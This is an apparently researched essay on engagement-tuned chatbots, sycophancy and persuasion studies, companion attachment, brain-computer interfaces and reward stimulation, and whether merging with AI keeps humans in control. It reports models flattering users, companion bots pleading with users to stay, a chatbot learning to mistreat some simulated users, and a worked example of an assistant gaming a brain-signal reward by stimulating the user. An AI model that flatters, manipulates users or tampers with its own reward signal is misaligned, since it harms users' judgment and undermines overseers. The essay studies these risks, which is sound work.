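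At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the cold ones more. But attachment grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose faster. At the end, people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start.

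The researchers interpret this as liking and wanting separating. Their data show the two moving in different directions, but the separation is much milder than in a person who craves a drug and no longer enjoys it. Even in the last session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones. Sadness at parting is also a rough measure of wanting. People had to work for access in Gunschera and colleagues' TikTok experiments, but in this study the researchers paid participants to attend scheduled sessions, so they couldn't show that they wanted the chatbot more by coming back more often. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

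In one test of behavior, participants could give up some of their time after the last session to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. But on average, the relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version got surprisingly many.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. But everyone was placed in one of four groups, so small fluctuations in someone's ratings could have put them in this one. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11.

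The change in future intentions is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can cause a preference shift. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, asked people before and after what they wanted, and found a difference. In a parallel study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, so repetition probably matters. But the four-week group answered at the end of their final session, and nobody knows how long the change lasted or whether people acted on it.

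The researchers chose λ themselves, so the chatbot's behavior in the trial didn't reflect any company's objective. They also compared their chatbot with 100 commercial and open models released from 2023 to 2025. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.3. In the trial, attachment and the wish for more AI companionship peaked at a λ of 0.5, while the warmest version put people off. Developers commonly tune models on ratings of single conversations, where a warm manner has its biggest advantage. That advantage would shrink if they judged a chatbot after a month, but a company that judged it by return visits might find that demand had grown over the same month.

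A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Participants who talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. The researchers suspect this difference reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm, because the politics group improved compared with people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group did not.

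The trial does not show which part of the warm manner mattered, because raising λ also made the model more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, its sycophancy score was 37% at a λ of −1.5 and 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness could therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

### What flattery does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agreement separately from friendliness. They first compared 11 leading models with people who had answered requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. On Reddit posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

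The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. After eight exchanges, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical version, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effect came from the chatbot agreeing with users, since a warm, human-like tone made no difference to either result in an experiment with written scenarios.

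People also rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. If companies train on such ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, the model learns to flatter people more because they like approval.

The "dependence" in the title is an overstatement. It refers to trust and a stated intention to return after one conversation, which a satisfied restaurant customer would also report. The comparison also exaggerates flattery's appeal. The researchers had instructed the critical version to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the 13% may reflect a reluctance to return for more criticism. A third, neutral version would have helped. The experiments do establish that approval works as a reward and can win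 people over while making them worse at judging their own conduct.

### The ChatGPT trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the other long randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

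The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the result could also arise if people whose month was going badly talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

In the randomized comparisons, people spent the most time with the expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, people assigned to that voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This suggests that engagement and dependence are not the same thing. However, the voice itself affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. The advantages of voice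 also faded among heavier users.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional conversations raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with political ones. The results may be compatible, since a free choice of topic is a very different baseline from an assigned policy debate. They suggest that "talking to AI about feelings" is too broad a category to have a single effect.

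Neither trial provides much evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and began with very low levels of dependence. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group over the month, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the season could have caused these changes instead.

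### Loneliness and heavy use

Most of the evidence on people who choose AI companions for themselves is correlational. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues asked users about their lives and their chatbots, and 237 users also donated their conversations. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but roughly half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

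Heavier users reported higher well-being. Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal. Confiding in other people, by contrast, usually goes with feeling better. But many of the most personal conversations concerned distress, and some concerned suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide and lower well-being to begin with. The links with intensity and confiding were also clear only when the researchers classified users by their stated reason for using the app, and weakened or disappeared under other measures.

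The headline's claim, "may worsen loneliness", goes further than a survey taken at one time can support. In the survey, companionship with a chatbot did not seem to make up for having few friends.

PsyPost reports on an observational study in which loneliness tended to precede the use of chatbots for companionship, and such use tended to precede more loneliness. The researchers urged caution because the analyses were exploratory. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. If chatbot use does increase loneliness, that would benefit a company that measures engagement, because its product would increase the need that brings people to it. But the pattern doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may be more likely to use them, and some might have become lonelier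 anyway.

There is decent evidence of short-term relief. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation a little more than the cold ones did, though the benefit shrank over the month. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, also finds relief for some users, but more reliance and loneliness among some heavy or emotionally expressive users. A lonely person may get real comfort from a chatbot, and that comfort is worth something even if it doesn't make the following month any better.

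### Whether this is attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call the pattern in heavy users. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of studies of people who lost an AI companion or saw it altered, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

Measurement is a large part of the problem. Many questionnaires began as tests for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, and were adapted by substituting "AI". According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some of these questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer who feels lost when ChatGPT is down could score as having withdrawal symptoms, although they would be just as lost without a search engine. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that some research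 defines AI addiction as excessive attachment, while other research emphasizes feeling incomplete without the technology.

The underlying studies are also weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies by how strong a conclusion they could support, rating six moderate and the other 16 lower. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have judged them differently, but even a more generous reviewer probably wouldn't find strong evidence of a new addiction in them.

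This should make people slower to call users addicts. But as with feeds, it does not show whether chatbots shift preferences, and the 5.8-point change in Kirk and colleagues' trial came from an ordinary sample of adults. Averages can also hide effects on a small group, like the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to mistreat.

### Persuasion

Chatbots have also become very good at changing opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity, apparently partly because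 it explained concretely what a donation would achieve.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written, and that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior as well as on attitudes.

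None of this is training in the sense that matters for inversion. Someone who donates to a charity after hearing a good argument for it has changed a belief and acted on it. That belief can last for years without being a drive. The chatbot did not have to reward the person, who need not come away wanting more conversations or anything else they didn't want before.

Persuasion would be more like training if a company could add it to everyday chatbot use a little at a time and change people's views without their noticing. These experiments didn't test that, because they studied conversations in which the AI was devoted to persuading someone.

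Studies of political persuasion are also a poor guide to the effects of companions. A political argument would interrupt most users' conversations, but users often come for approval and company, which a companion can supply in every message. Kirk and colleagues' trial is more informative about the effects of repeated warmth, and it found modest changes after a total of two or three hours of conversation.

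### Rules in California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

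Telling users that they are talking to an AI is worthwhile, but the evidence suggests that it won't reduce the AI's influence much. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, it affected both groups' judgment about equally. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew all along that they were talking to an AI, and some grew attached anyway. An early version of the California bill addressed engagement directly by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

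In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that addressed more of the design of AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would be barred from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and would have to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would also be barred from obstructing users who want to leave, and would have to stop promptly when a user asks to end the conversation. A rule like that would cover chatbots that plead with users to stay or describe grabbing their arm, and probably those that say they have one more thing to tell them.

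## What a direct link to the brain would add

Feeds and chatbots can reward people only with content, such as a video, a like or a kind reply. Users have to see or hear it, and they may find it dull. A brain-computer interface could let an AI measure users' responses more directly, which engineers call reading, and perhaps change their brain activity without any content, which they call writing.

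### Reading and writing

A read-only brain device records neural activity, and its software uses the recording to infer, for example, which way a paralyzed person is trying to move a hand. An AI connected to it would learn faster what its user intends, but it could still reward the user only by putting something on a screen.

Reading brain activity could still make training by content more effective. Return visits are a slow and noisy training signal, but a brain response to each video would arrive within seconds, even from users who never press a button.

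A device that reads the brain can also help to train it. In 1969 the neurophysiologist Eberhard Fetz recorded single cells in the motor cortex of monkeys and gave the animals ordinary food when the recording showed a cell firing faster. The monkeys learned to make the cell fire faster. Musk's expectation that the machine will do almost all of the adapting is therefore too simple.

What a device adds by writing to the brain depends on which part it stimulates. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots of light, so the device works like a crude screen, and a user could still find what it shows boring. Stimulating reward circuitry could produce the reward directly.

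### What Neuralink has built and announced

Neuralink's publicly reported human implants only read brain activity. According to R&D World, a robot inserts flexible threads carrying about 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, human trials began in 2024, when the first recipient moved a cursor by thinking, and recipients can now play World of Warcraft. In another trial, the implant turned imagined speech into audible words, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

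In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind meant to support an application for approval, in people with the paralyzing disease ALS. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then. The FDA has not approved the implant, and Neuralink did not say how many people the trial would include or when it would end.

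Neuralink also trains its software on its users' brain activity. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company gathered more than 50,000 hours of neural recordings from trial participants over more than two years. As with a feed, users supply the data and a company trains the software. But this software is trained to work out what the user is trying to do, so if the user intends to move the cursor left, a good decoder moves it left. This is one of the clearest existing cases of a person directing an AI through a brain link, although it concerns commands, not drives.

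Blindsight, Neuralink's planned second product, would write to the brain by sending signals from a camera to the visual cortex of blind people. In June 2025 Musk said the first human implants would come within six to 12 months and that the device was already working in monkeys. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found no public report of a human implant by October 11, 2026, well after that deadline. On December 3 Musk said the first one was imminent. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, notes that Neuralink had disclosed no human data and registered no trial for restoring vision.

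Other researchers have already sent signals into the human visual cortex. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that surgeons recently gave a third blind person a wireless implant developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its developers compare using it to looking through the holes of a colander. It can't show faces or text, and users still need a cane or guide dog.

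Neither Neuralink's current implants nor Blindsight targets reward circuitry. The nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum that researchers most often stimulate to change motivation, is several centimeters below the surface. The most invasive current interfaces reach only a few millimeters into the brain, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

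### What Merge Labs plans

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to reach much deeper into the brain. In January 2026 it announced about $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI and other investors. Its founders told Core Memory that they would start by using ultrasound to detect neurons' activity, with proteins that make it easier to pick up. Ultrasound can travel many centimeters into brain tissue, so the technique could in principle reach reward circuitry.

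Merge Labs aims to send information into the brain as well as read from it. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want such a device to be read-only. But Merge's launch post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), describes using ultrasound and similar methods to "transmit and receive information". Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder, told Core Memory that ultrasound could potentially also modulate brain activity. He didn't mention reward, and the company has announced no plan to stimulate the brain's reward system.

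So far these are only aims. BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* lists the device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. Core Memory reports that most of the technology doesn't yet exist in a form usable in a mainstream medical device. Merge has not said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Gene therapy is the most likely way, but none currently available spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, drawing on coverage in *Nature*, says the technology will take decades to develop.

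Without added proteins, ultrasound tracks the blood flow that follows neural activity. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives the lag as one to two seconds. A two-second lag would make it hard to steer a cursor but would be short enough to record how someone responded to a video. Zhang also describes ultrasound systems that both read and modulate the brain as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The skull is another obstacle, and Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, notes that researchers have imaged people's brains during surgery and through a special skull implant that lets sound pass.

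OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) adds that these interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and work with limited and noisy signals. The noisier the signal, the more the software has to guess. If a signal could mean "show me the news" or "show me something fun", whoever trains the software decides which guess it favors.

### Rewarding the brain directly

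In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University implanted electrodes at several sites in the brains of 15 rats and reported that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the researchers switched off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing. In a later experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation, and some chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

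Ordinary reward learning limits itself, because the error r − V in the app example shrinks as V approaches r. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs escape this limit because they trigger dopamine release however well the user predicts them. A simple version of the model keeps the error from ever falling below a fixed amount D:

V ← V + 0.1 × max(r − V + D, D)

In the sparse design, r = 0.5 and V starts at 0.2. If D = 0.5, V passes 0.5 on the fifth opening and then rises by 0.05 with each opening, reaching 0.78 after ten and 5.28 after 100. Without D, it would never exceed 0.5. V can exceed 1 because it is a learned value here, not a probability.

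Experiments support part of this. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues gave rats sugar after two cues, one of which the rats had already learned to associate with sugar. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the second cue too, so the stimulation had acted as a prediction error. But Redish's model also predicts that rats should keep learning about redundant cues for cocaine, and Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that rats did not. A device might therefore be able to create a prediction error in the brain without making the learned value grow forever.

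The human evidence consists of a few cases. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a patient who, given a button that stimulated his septal area, pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. The patient was a gay man, and they were using stimulation to try to make him attracted to women. They said they had succeeded. The case is notorious today, and the evidence is one patient and the experimenters' own account. But it shows that more than 50 years ago people had already thought of using reward stimulation to change someone's desires. Berridge has questioned whether electrodes like this one produced much pleasure, rather than an urge to press again.

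In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Her immediate desires conflicted sharply with her considered preference, even though no company was trying to keep her using the device.

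A milder case, published in 2012, concerned a man whose stimulator had relieved his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He asked his doctors for a higher setting so he would feel happier, and they declined. His request may have been reasonable, since people take many things to feel happier. But the stimulation had already changed his mood and may also have influenced his request, so the request alone wasn't enough to decide whether to raise the setting.

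### Stimulation that reduces craving

Doctors have also stimulated the nucleus accumbens to treat addiction. In 2023 Patrick Bach and colleagues reported a trial in which 12 people with severe alcohol addiction received either real or sham deep brain stimulation for six months. The real treatment did not significantly delay their return to drinking, which was the trial's main outcome. On secondary measures, it appeared to reduce craving and increase days without alcohol, but with 12 people those findings are tentative.

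Focused ultrasound can reach the same region without surgery. In 2025 Ali Rezai and colleagues reported that they gave eight people with severe opioid addiction one session each. Ninety days later, their craving had fallen by 91% on average. But the study had no sham group, and people who receive an impressive new treatment often improve for reasons other than the treatment itself.

Rats press compulsively for stimulation, yet stimulating a nearby region could reduce craving. Researchers don't fully understand why, and the effect probably depends on the exact site and pattern of stimulation. Timing also matters. A rat gets a pulse for each press, but a patient whose stimulator runs all day gets the same current whether they drink, work or sleep, so it doesn't reinforce any one of these.

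Some newer devices respond to brain activity. In a 2022 pilot study, Rajat Shivacharan and colleagues treated two people with obesity and binge eating. The implants detected activity in the nucleus accumbens associated with craving, then stimulated the same region. After six months, both patients had fewer episodes of uncontrolled eating and weighed less.

This device records from and stimulates the reward circuitry, but it serves a goal that the patients chose. A company could make stimulation depend on opening an app or staying in a conversation. That would count as training toward the company's objective if it changed the user's habits. Nobody has reported building such a product, and the treatments show that access to reward circuitry can be used to help people resist a drive as well as to strengthen it.

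### Training AI on brain signals

The hope is that a brain link would let human drives train an AI directly, instead of through clicks and ratings. A brain signal could be faster and could reveal disapproval that a user never bothers to express.

The best-studied candidate is the error-related potential, a voltage change that scalp electrodes can detect within about half a second of a person noticing a mistake. In 2015 Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues used it to teach devices, including a robotic arm. Twelve people watched the devices move, and when software detected an error signal, it counted the latest movement as bad. Through reinforcement learning, the devices learned to reach the targets the people had in mind, without the people having to control each movement.

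The signal also works when people don't know they are giving it. In a 2016 experiment by Thorsten Zander and colleagues, 19 people watched a cursor jump around a grid while software adjusted the jumps according to how their brains responded. The cursor reached its target in about half as many moves as random jumping would have taken, yet the participants didn't know they were influencing it. This would be convenient in an assistant, but it also means people could train a system without agreeing to it.

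Other experiments have decoded something closer to liking. In 2021 Michiel Spapé and colleagues recorded the brain responses of 30 people looking at computer-generated faces, and used those responses to generate new faces for each person. Participants found the new faces attractive in more than 80% of cases. In 2015 Brandi Marsh and colleagues reported that monkeys' motor cortex also carries information about whether they expect a reward. An implant placed there to read movement might therefore reveal something about satisfaction too.

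### When the system can change the signal

Suppose an assistant drafts emails. After each draft, a decoder reads the user's brain and gives the assistant +1 if the user seems satisfied and −1 if not. If q is the probability that the user really feels satisfied and p is the decoder's accuracy, the assistant's average score is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Now give the assistant another option, which is to stimulate the user's reward circuitry along with a poor draft. With invented figures for q, the scores are:

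| What the assistant does | Chance the user feels satisfied | Average score, 80% accurate decoder | Average score, perfect decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good draft | 90% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Poor draft | 20% | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| Poor draft with stimulation | 99% | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Without stimulation, the assistant learns to write good email drafts, even from a noisy decoder. When stimulation is added, a poor draft gets the highest score because the decoder correctly detects that the user feels satisfied. A more accurate decoder doesn't help, since it widens the gaps between scores without changing their order.

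The incentive is the same as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Stimulation would make it much easier to act on, because the assistant wouldn't have to find content that worked. One safeguard is to prevent software trained on the signal from controlling the stimulator. Another is to ignore any signal recorded during or soon after stimulation.

These safeguards wouldn't make it safe to train an assistant on signals from a read-only device. Flattery might well register in the brain as satisfaction, so the assistant could learn to flatter, as GPT-4o did.

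Error signals depend partly on what a person expects, as reward prediction errors do, so an assistant could minimize them by being consistently mediocre. Suppose every draft has a value of 0.3 to the user. If the user at first expects 0.8, the first draft produces an error of −0.5. Once the user has learned to expect 0.3, the error is zero, even though the drafts are no better.

A signal of this kind is most useful for narrow tasks in which the person has a clear goal and can immediately see the machine's mistakes, as with Iturrate and colleagues' robotic arm. For an AI that advises people or chooses what they watch, their immediate response is a poor substitute for what they want on reflection. Brain signals could still help if developers checked them against people's later judgments and gave those judgments more weight.

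### Rules on influencing users through neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the recommendation asks governments to prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict its use for "nudging", and ban marketing to people through neurotechnology while they sleep.

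A brochure on the recommendation, published by three of UNESCO's national commissions, says governments should guard against manipulation, especially by devices that "exploit the dopamine reward system". It says they should also address closed-loop environments, which respond to a user's brain activity as it happens, and protect children from compulsive use of brain-controlled games. The recommendation also covers other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, so it would apply to some products that don't connect to the brain. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission, adds that regulation should be stricter for products that influence behavior or foster addiction.

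The recommendation is not legally binding, and people can disagree about what counts as "manipulative". A company could say it uses neural data only to show people what they enjoy. To judge that claim, a regulator would need to know what the company trains its software to increase and whether it checks the result against what users prefer on reflection.

Some binding rules cover parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means. Because the ban requires significant harm, it could leave out a product that only makes people want to use it somewhat more. Colorado and California treat neural data as sensitive personal information, which gives people some control over what companies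 collect but doesn't directly limit how devices stimulate the brain.

Medical regulators have more power over stimulation, though they mainly assess whether a device is safe and works as intended. The EU's medical device rules also cover some brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes, but the text refers to electrical currents and magnetic or electromagnetic fields. Ultrasound consists of pressure waves, so a consumer device that stimulates the brain with it might not be covered.

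## Does this defeat the case for merging with AI?

Engagement-tuned products give critics an argument against merging that holds however good brain implants become. It has four premises:

1. Merging keeps humans in control of AI only if human drives set what the AI pursues.
2. In the digital layer that people already use, company metrics largely set it.
3. That layer changes what people want.
4. A closer link between brain and AI would leave company metrics in charge and make the changes larger.

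If all four are true, merging alone doesn't secure human control and may weaken it.

Some advocates of merging don't promise that it would give humans control of AI. Musk told Rogan that people will not control AI and should join it, and Altman similarly wants to avoid a contest between two species. Someone who hopes only for a partnership with AI can reject the first premise, but they still have to say what humans would contribute. Musk's answer is that humans would supply the will. If a company's metric shapes that will, humans contribute much less than he suggests.

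### Pleasing a drive and serving a person

The first premise, as worded, is too easy to satisfy. Musk's benign AI would try to make the limbic system happy, and a good video feed arguably does that already, since its operator has to find videos that people respond to. If that is enough for human drives to count as directing the AI, the premise also implies that TikTok's users control TikTok.

The premise depends on distinguishing a drive's object from its signal. The object of hunger is food, and the signal is the pleasure and relief that eating normally brings. Technology can separate the two. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, an essay that Tim Urban based partly on interviews with Musk, describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf in which a brain interface would supply the enjoyment of chocolate cake without the cake, while the body received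 nutrition suited to its needs.

A companion app may do something similar for loneliness. Lonely people presumably want other people who know them and would notice if they disappeared, while the signal is the feeling that somebody is listening. An AI that could produce that feeling directly might keep the limbic system satisfied indefinitely without supplying anything the drives are directed at.

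Musk's favorite evidence for his analogy, the effort people put into sex without reproducing, is actually a warning on this point. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but the cortex lets people satisfy the desire without reproducing. That suits people well enough, since they have no duty to pursue what natural selection favored. But if an AI treated human drives the same way, it would satisfy them without serving people's own purposes.

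Requiring the AI to deliver the objects of people's drives would be an improvement, but people often don't want those either. In Urban's essay, the author Ramez Naam imagines telling a brain interface to make him hungry around noon and then adding, "Turn down the sugar cravings, though." Here the person controls the drive, which reverses Musk's hierarchy. People already do this without implants. Someone trying to stop drinking may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant. And a person who chooses Cerf's imaginary cake after careful thought has not lost control.

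So considered preferences should override drives when the two conflict. Drives still matter, because people need them to form considered preferences. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues found that people with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps connect emotion with planning could still reason well but made disastrous decisions in daily life. Considered preferences are also hard to identify. Quanta Magazine points out that people often act against their own values, that values change over a lifetime, and that it isn't clear whose values a machine should learn.

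This version of the premise is more plausible, but it gives the critic more to prove. People can pick up a habit from an app and be glad of it, so a habit alone doesn't show a loss of control. The critic has to show that a product widens the gap between what people do and what they would choose on reflection, or that it distorts their reflection.

### Whether company metrics are in charge

Altman conceded much of the second premise when he wrote that the algorithms behind feeds and search optimize for what their creators tell them to. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks make a similar but more qualified claim in a passage quoted by Downes, writing that what a smartphone does reflects "at least in part" the goals of the companies that made it and its software.

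The qualifier "at least in part" is about right, because the premise is true of engagement-tuned feeds and many companion apps but not of everything on a phone. A map app mostly takes people where they ask to go. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown stresses how much phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes.

A defender of these products can also say that users choose them, pay for some of them and give feedback. Brown and Brooks offer a way to judge how much that choice achieves. In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, they argue that people and phones began as a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, but that some popular apps have become more like parasites because they serve their makers and advertisers better than their users.

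Brown and Brooks compare phones to the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish and sometimes cheats by biting its client. The client feels the bite and can chase the cleaner away or stop visiting, which deters most cleaners from cheating. Phone users often can't tell when an app is working against them, and leaving is hard when banks and governments provide their services through apps. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably fix the relationship.

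They are a little too pessimistic, because people can delete a feed, as Altman did with TikTok, and keep their banking app. But deleting a feed is hardest for the people with the strongest habits, who have the most reason to do it.

Charging users a subscription helps less than one might expect. Suppose an app charges $20 a month and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If a redesign cuts cancellations to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500, whether people stay because the app is better or because they find it harder to leave. The company does lose its reason to maximize minutes. If each conversation costs it money, it would prefer subscribers who pay and seldom open the app, as a gym might. But a subscription only replaces minutes with retention as the company's metric, and users influence retention only to the extent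 that the unhappy ones cancel.

Feedback has the same limitation, because the operator decides what to do with a thumbs-down.

Hudson raises a different objection in a blog post replying to Altman's essay. Hudson thinks that many of the problems people blame on feeds, such as polarization, are older trends that technology has made worse. Hudson also thinks that using a tool or trusting its answers isn't merging with it, joking that if tool use counted, the merge would already have started in crows.

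If that is right, we may learn little about implants from today's feeds. But Hudson's example of a tool is a laser for measuring gaps, whose manufacturer gains nothing by changing how wide customers want their gaps to be. A feed's operator can gain by changing what users want, and an implant's operator might too, whether or not we call either one a merge. Musk and Altman also can't easily use Hudson's objection, because both describe phones as an early stage of what they are proposing.

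### How much the changes matter

The third premise is true in a modest form. When researchers paid people to use their phones less, their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, and a month with a warm chatbot made people somewhat more inclined to seek AI companionship. But most of the measured effects are small, some studies found none, and nobody has shown that small shifts add up over the years. The evidence falls well short of showing that engagement-tuned AI has already taken over human drives.

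The small effects are only partly reassuring. In most of these experiments, nobody had tuned the product specifically to change what people wanted, so the results don't show how much a system could change users if that were the most profitable thing it could do. None of the participants had a device in the brain, so the results also don't show how large the effects would be with one.

### Implants that people buy for a function

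The fourth premise makes two claims, one about who would be in charge and one about how much people would change. A defender of implants has a good reply to the first. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Musk describes the company's two main implants as aids for paralysis and blindness, and hopes that later technology will help people walk and use their hands again. A paralyzed person can easily tell whether an implant moves the cursor where they want. The company has to make the implant work and has no obvious reason to keep them scrolling.

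That is a strong reply about the implant itself, but the AI on the other end of the link can be a separate product. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, describes a demonstration by a participant in Neuralink's VOICE study for people who have lost the ability to speak. The participant phoned his wife using a synthetic voice, and also called up Grok by thought and gave it a task.

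Grok is also the chatbot whose companions reward long conversations. This doesn't mean Grok handled the task badly, but a decoder can convey a request perfectly to a chatbot whose maker has tuned it for engagement. Musk's long-term plan also separates the interface from the AI. According to Wait But Why, the tertiary layer would connect the brain to a customized AI in the cloud, running on somebody else's computers.

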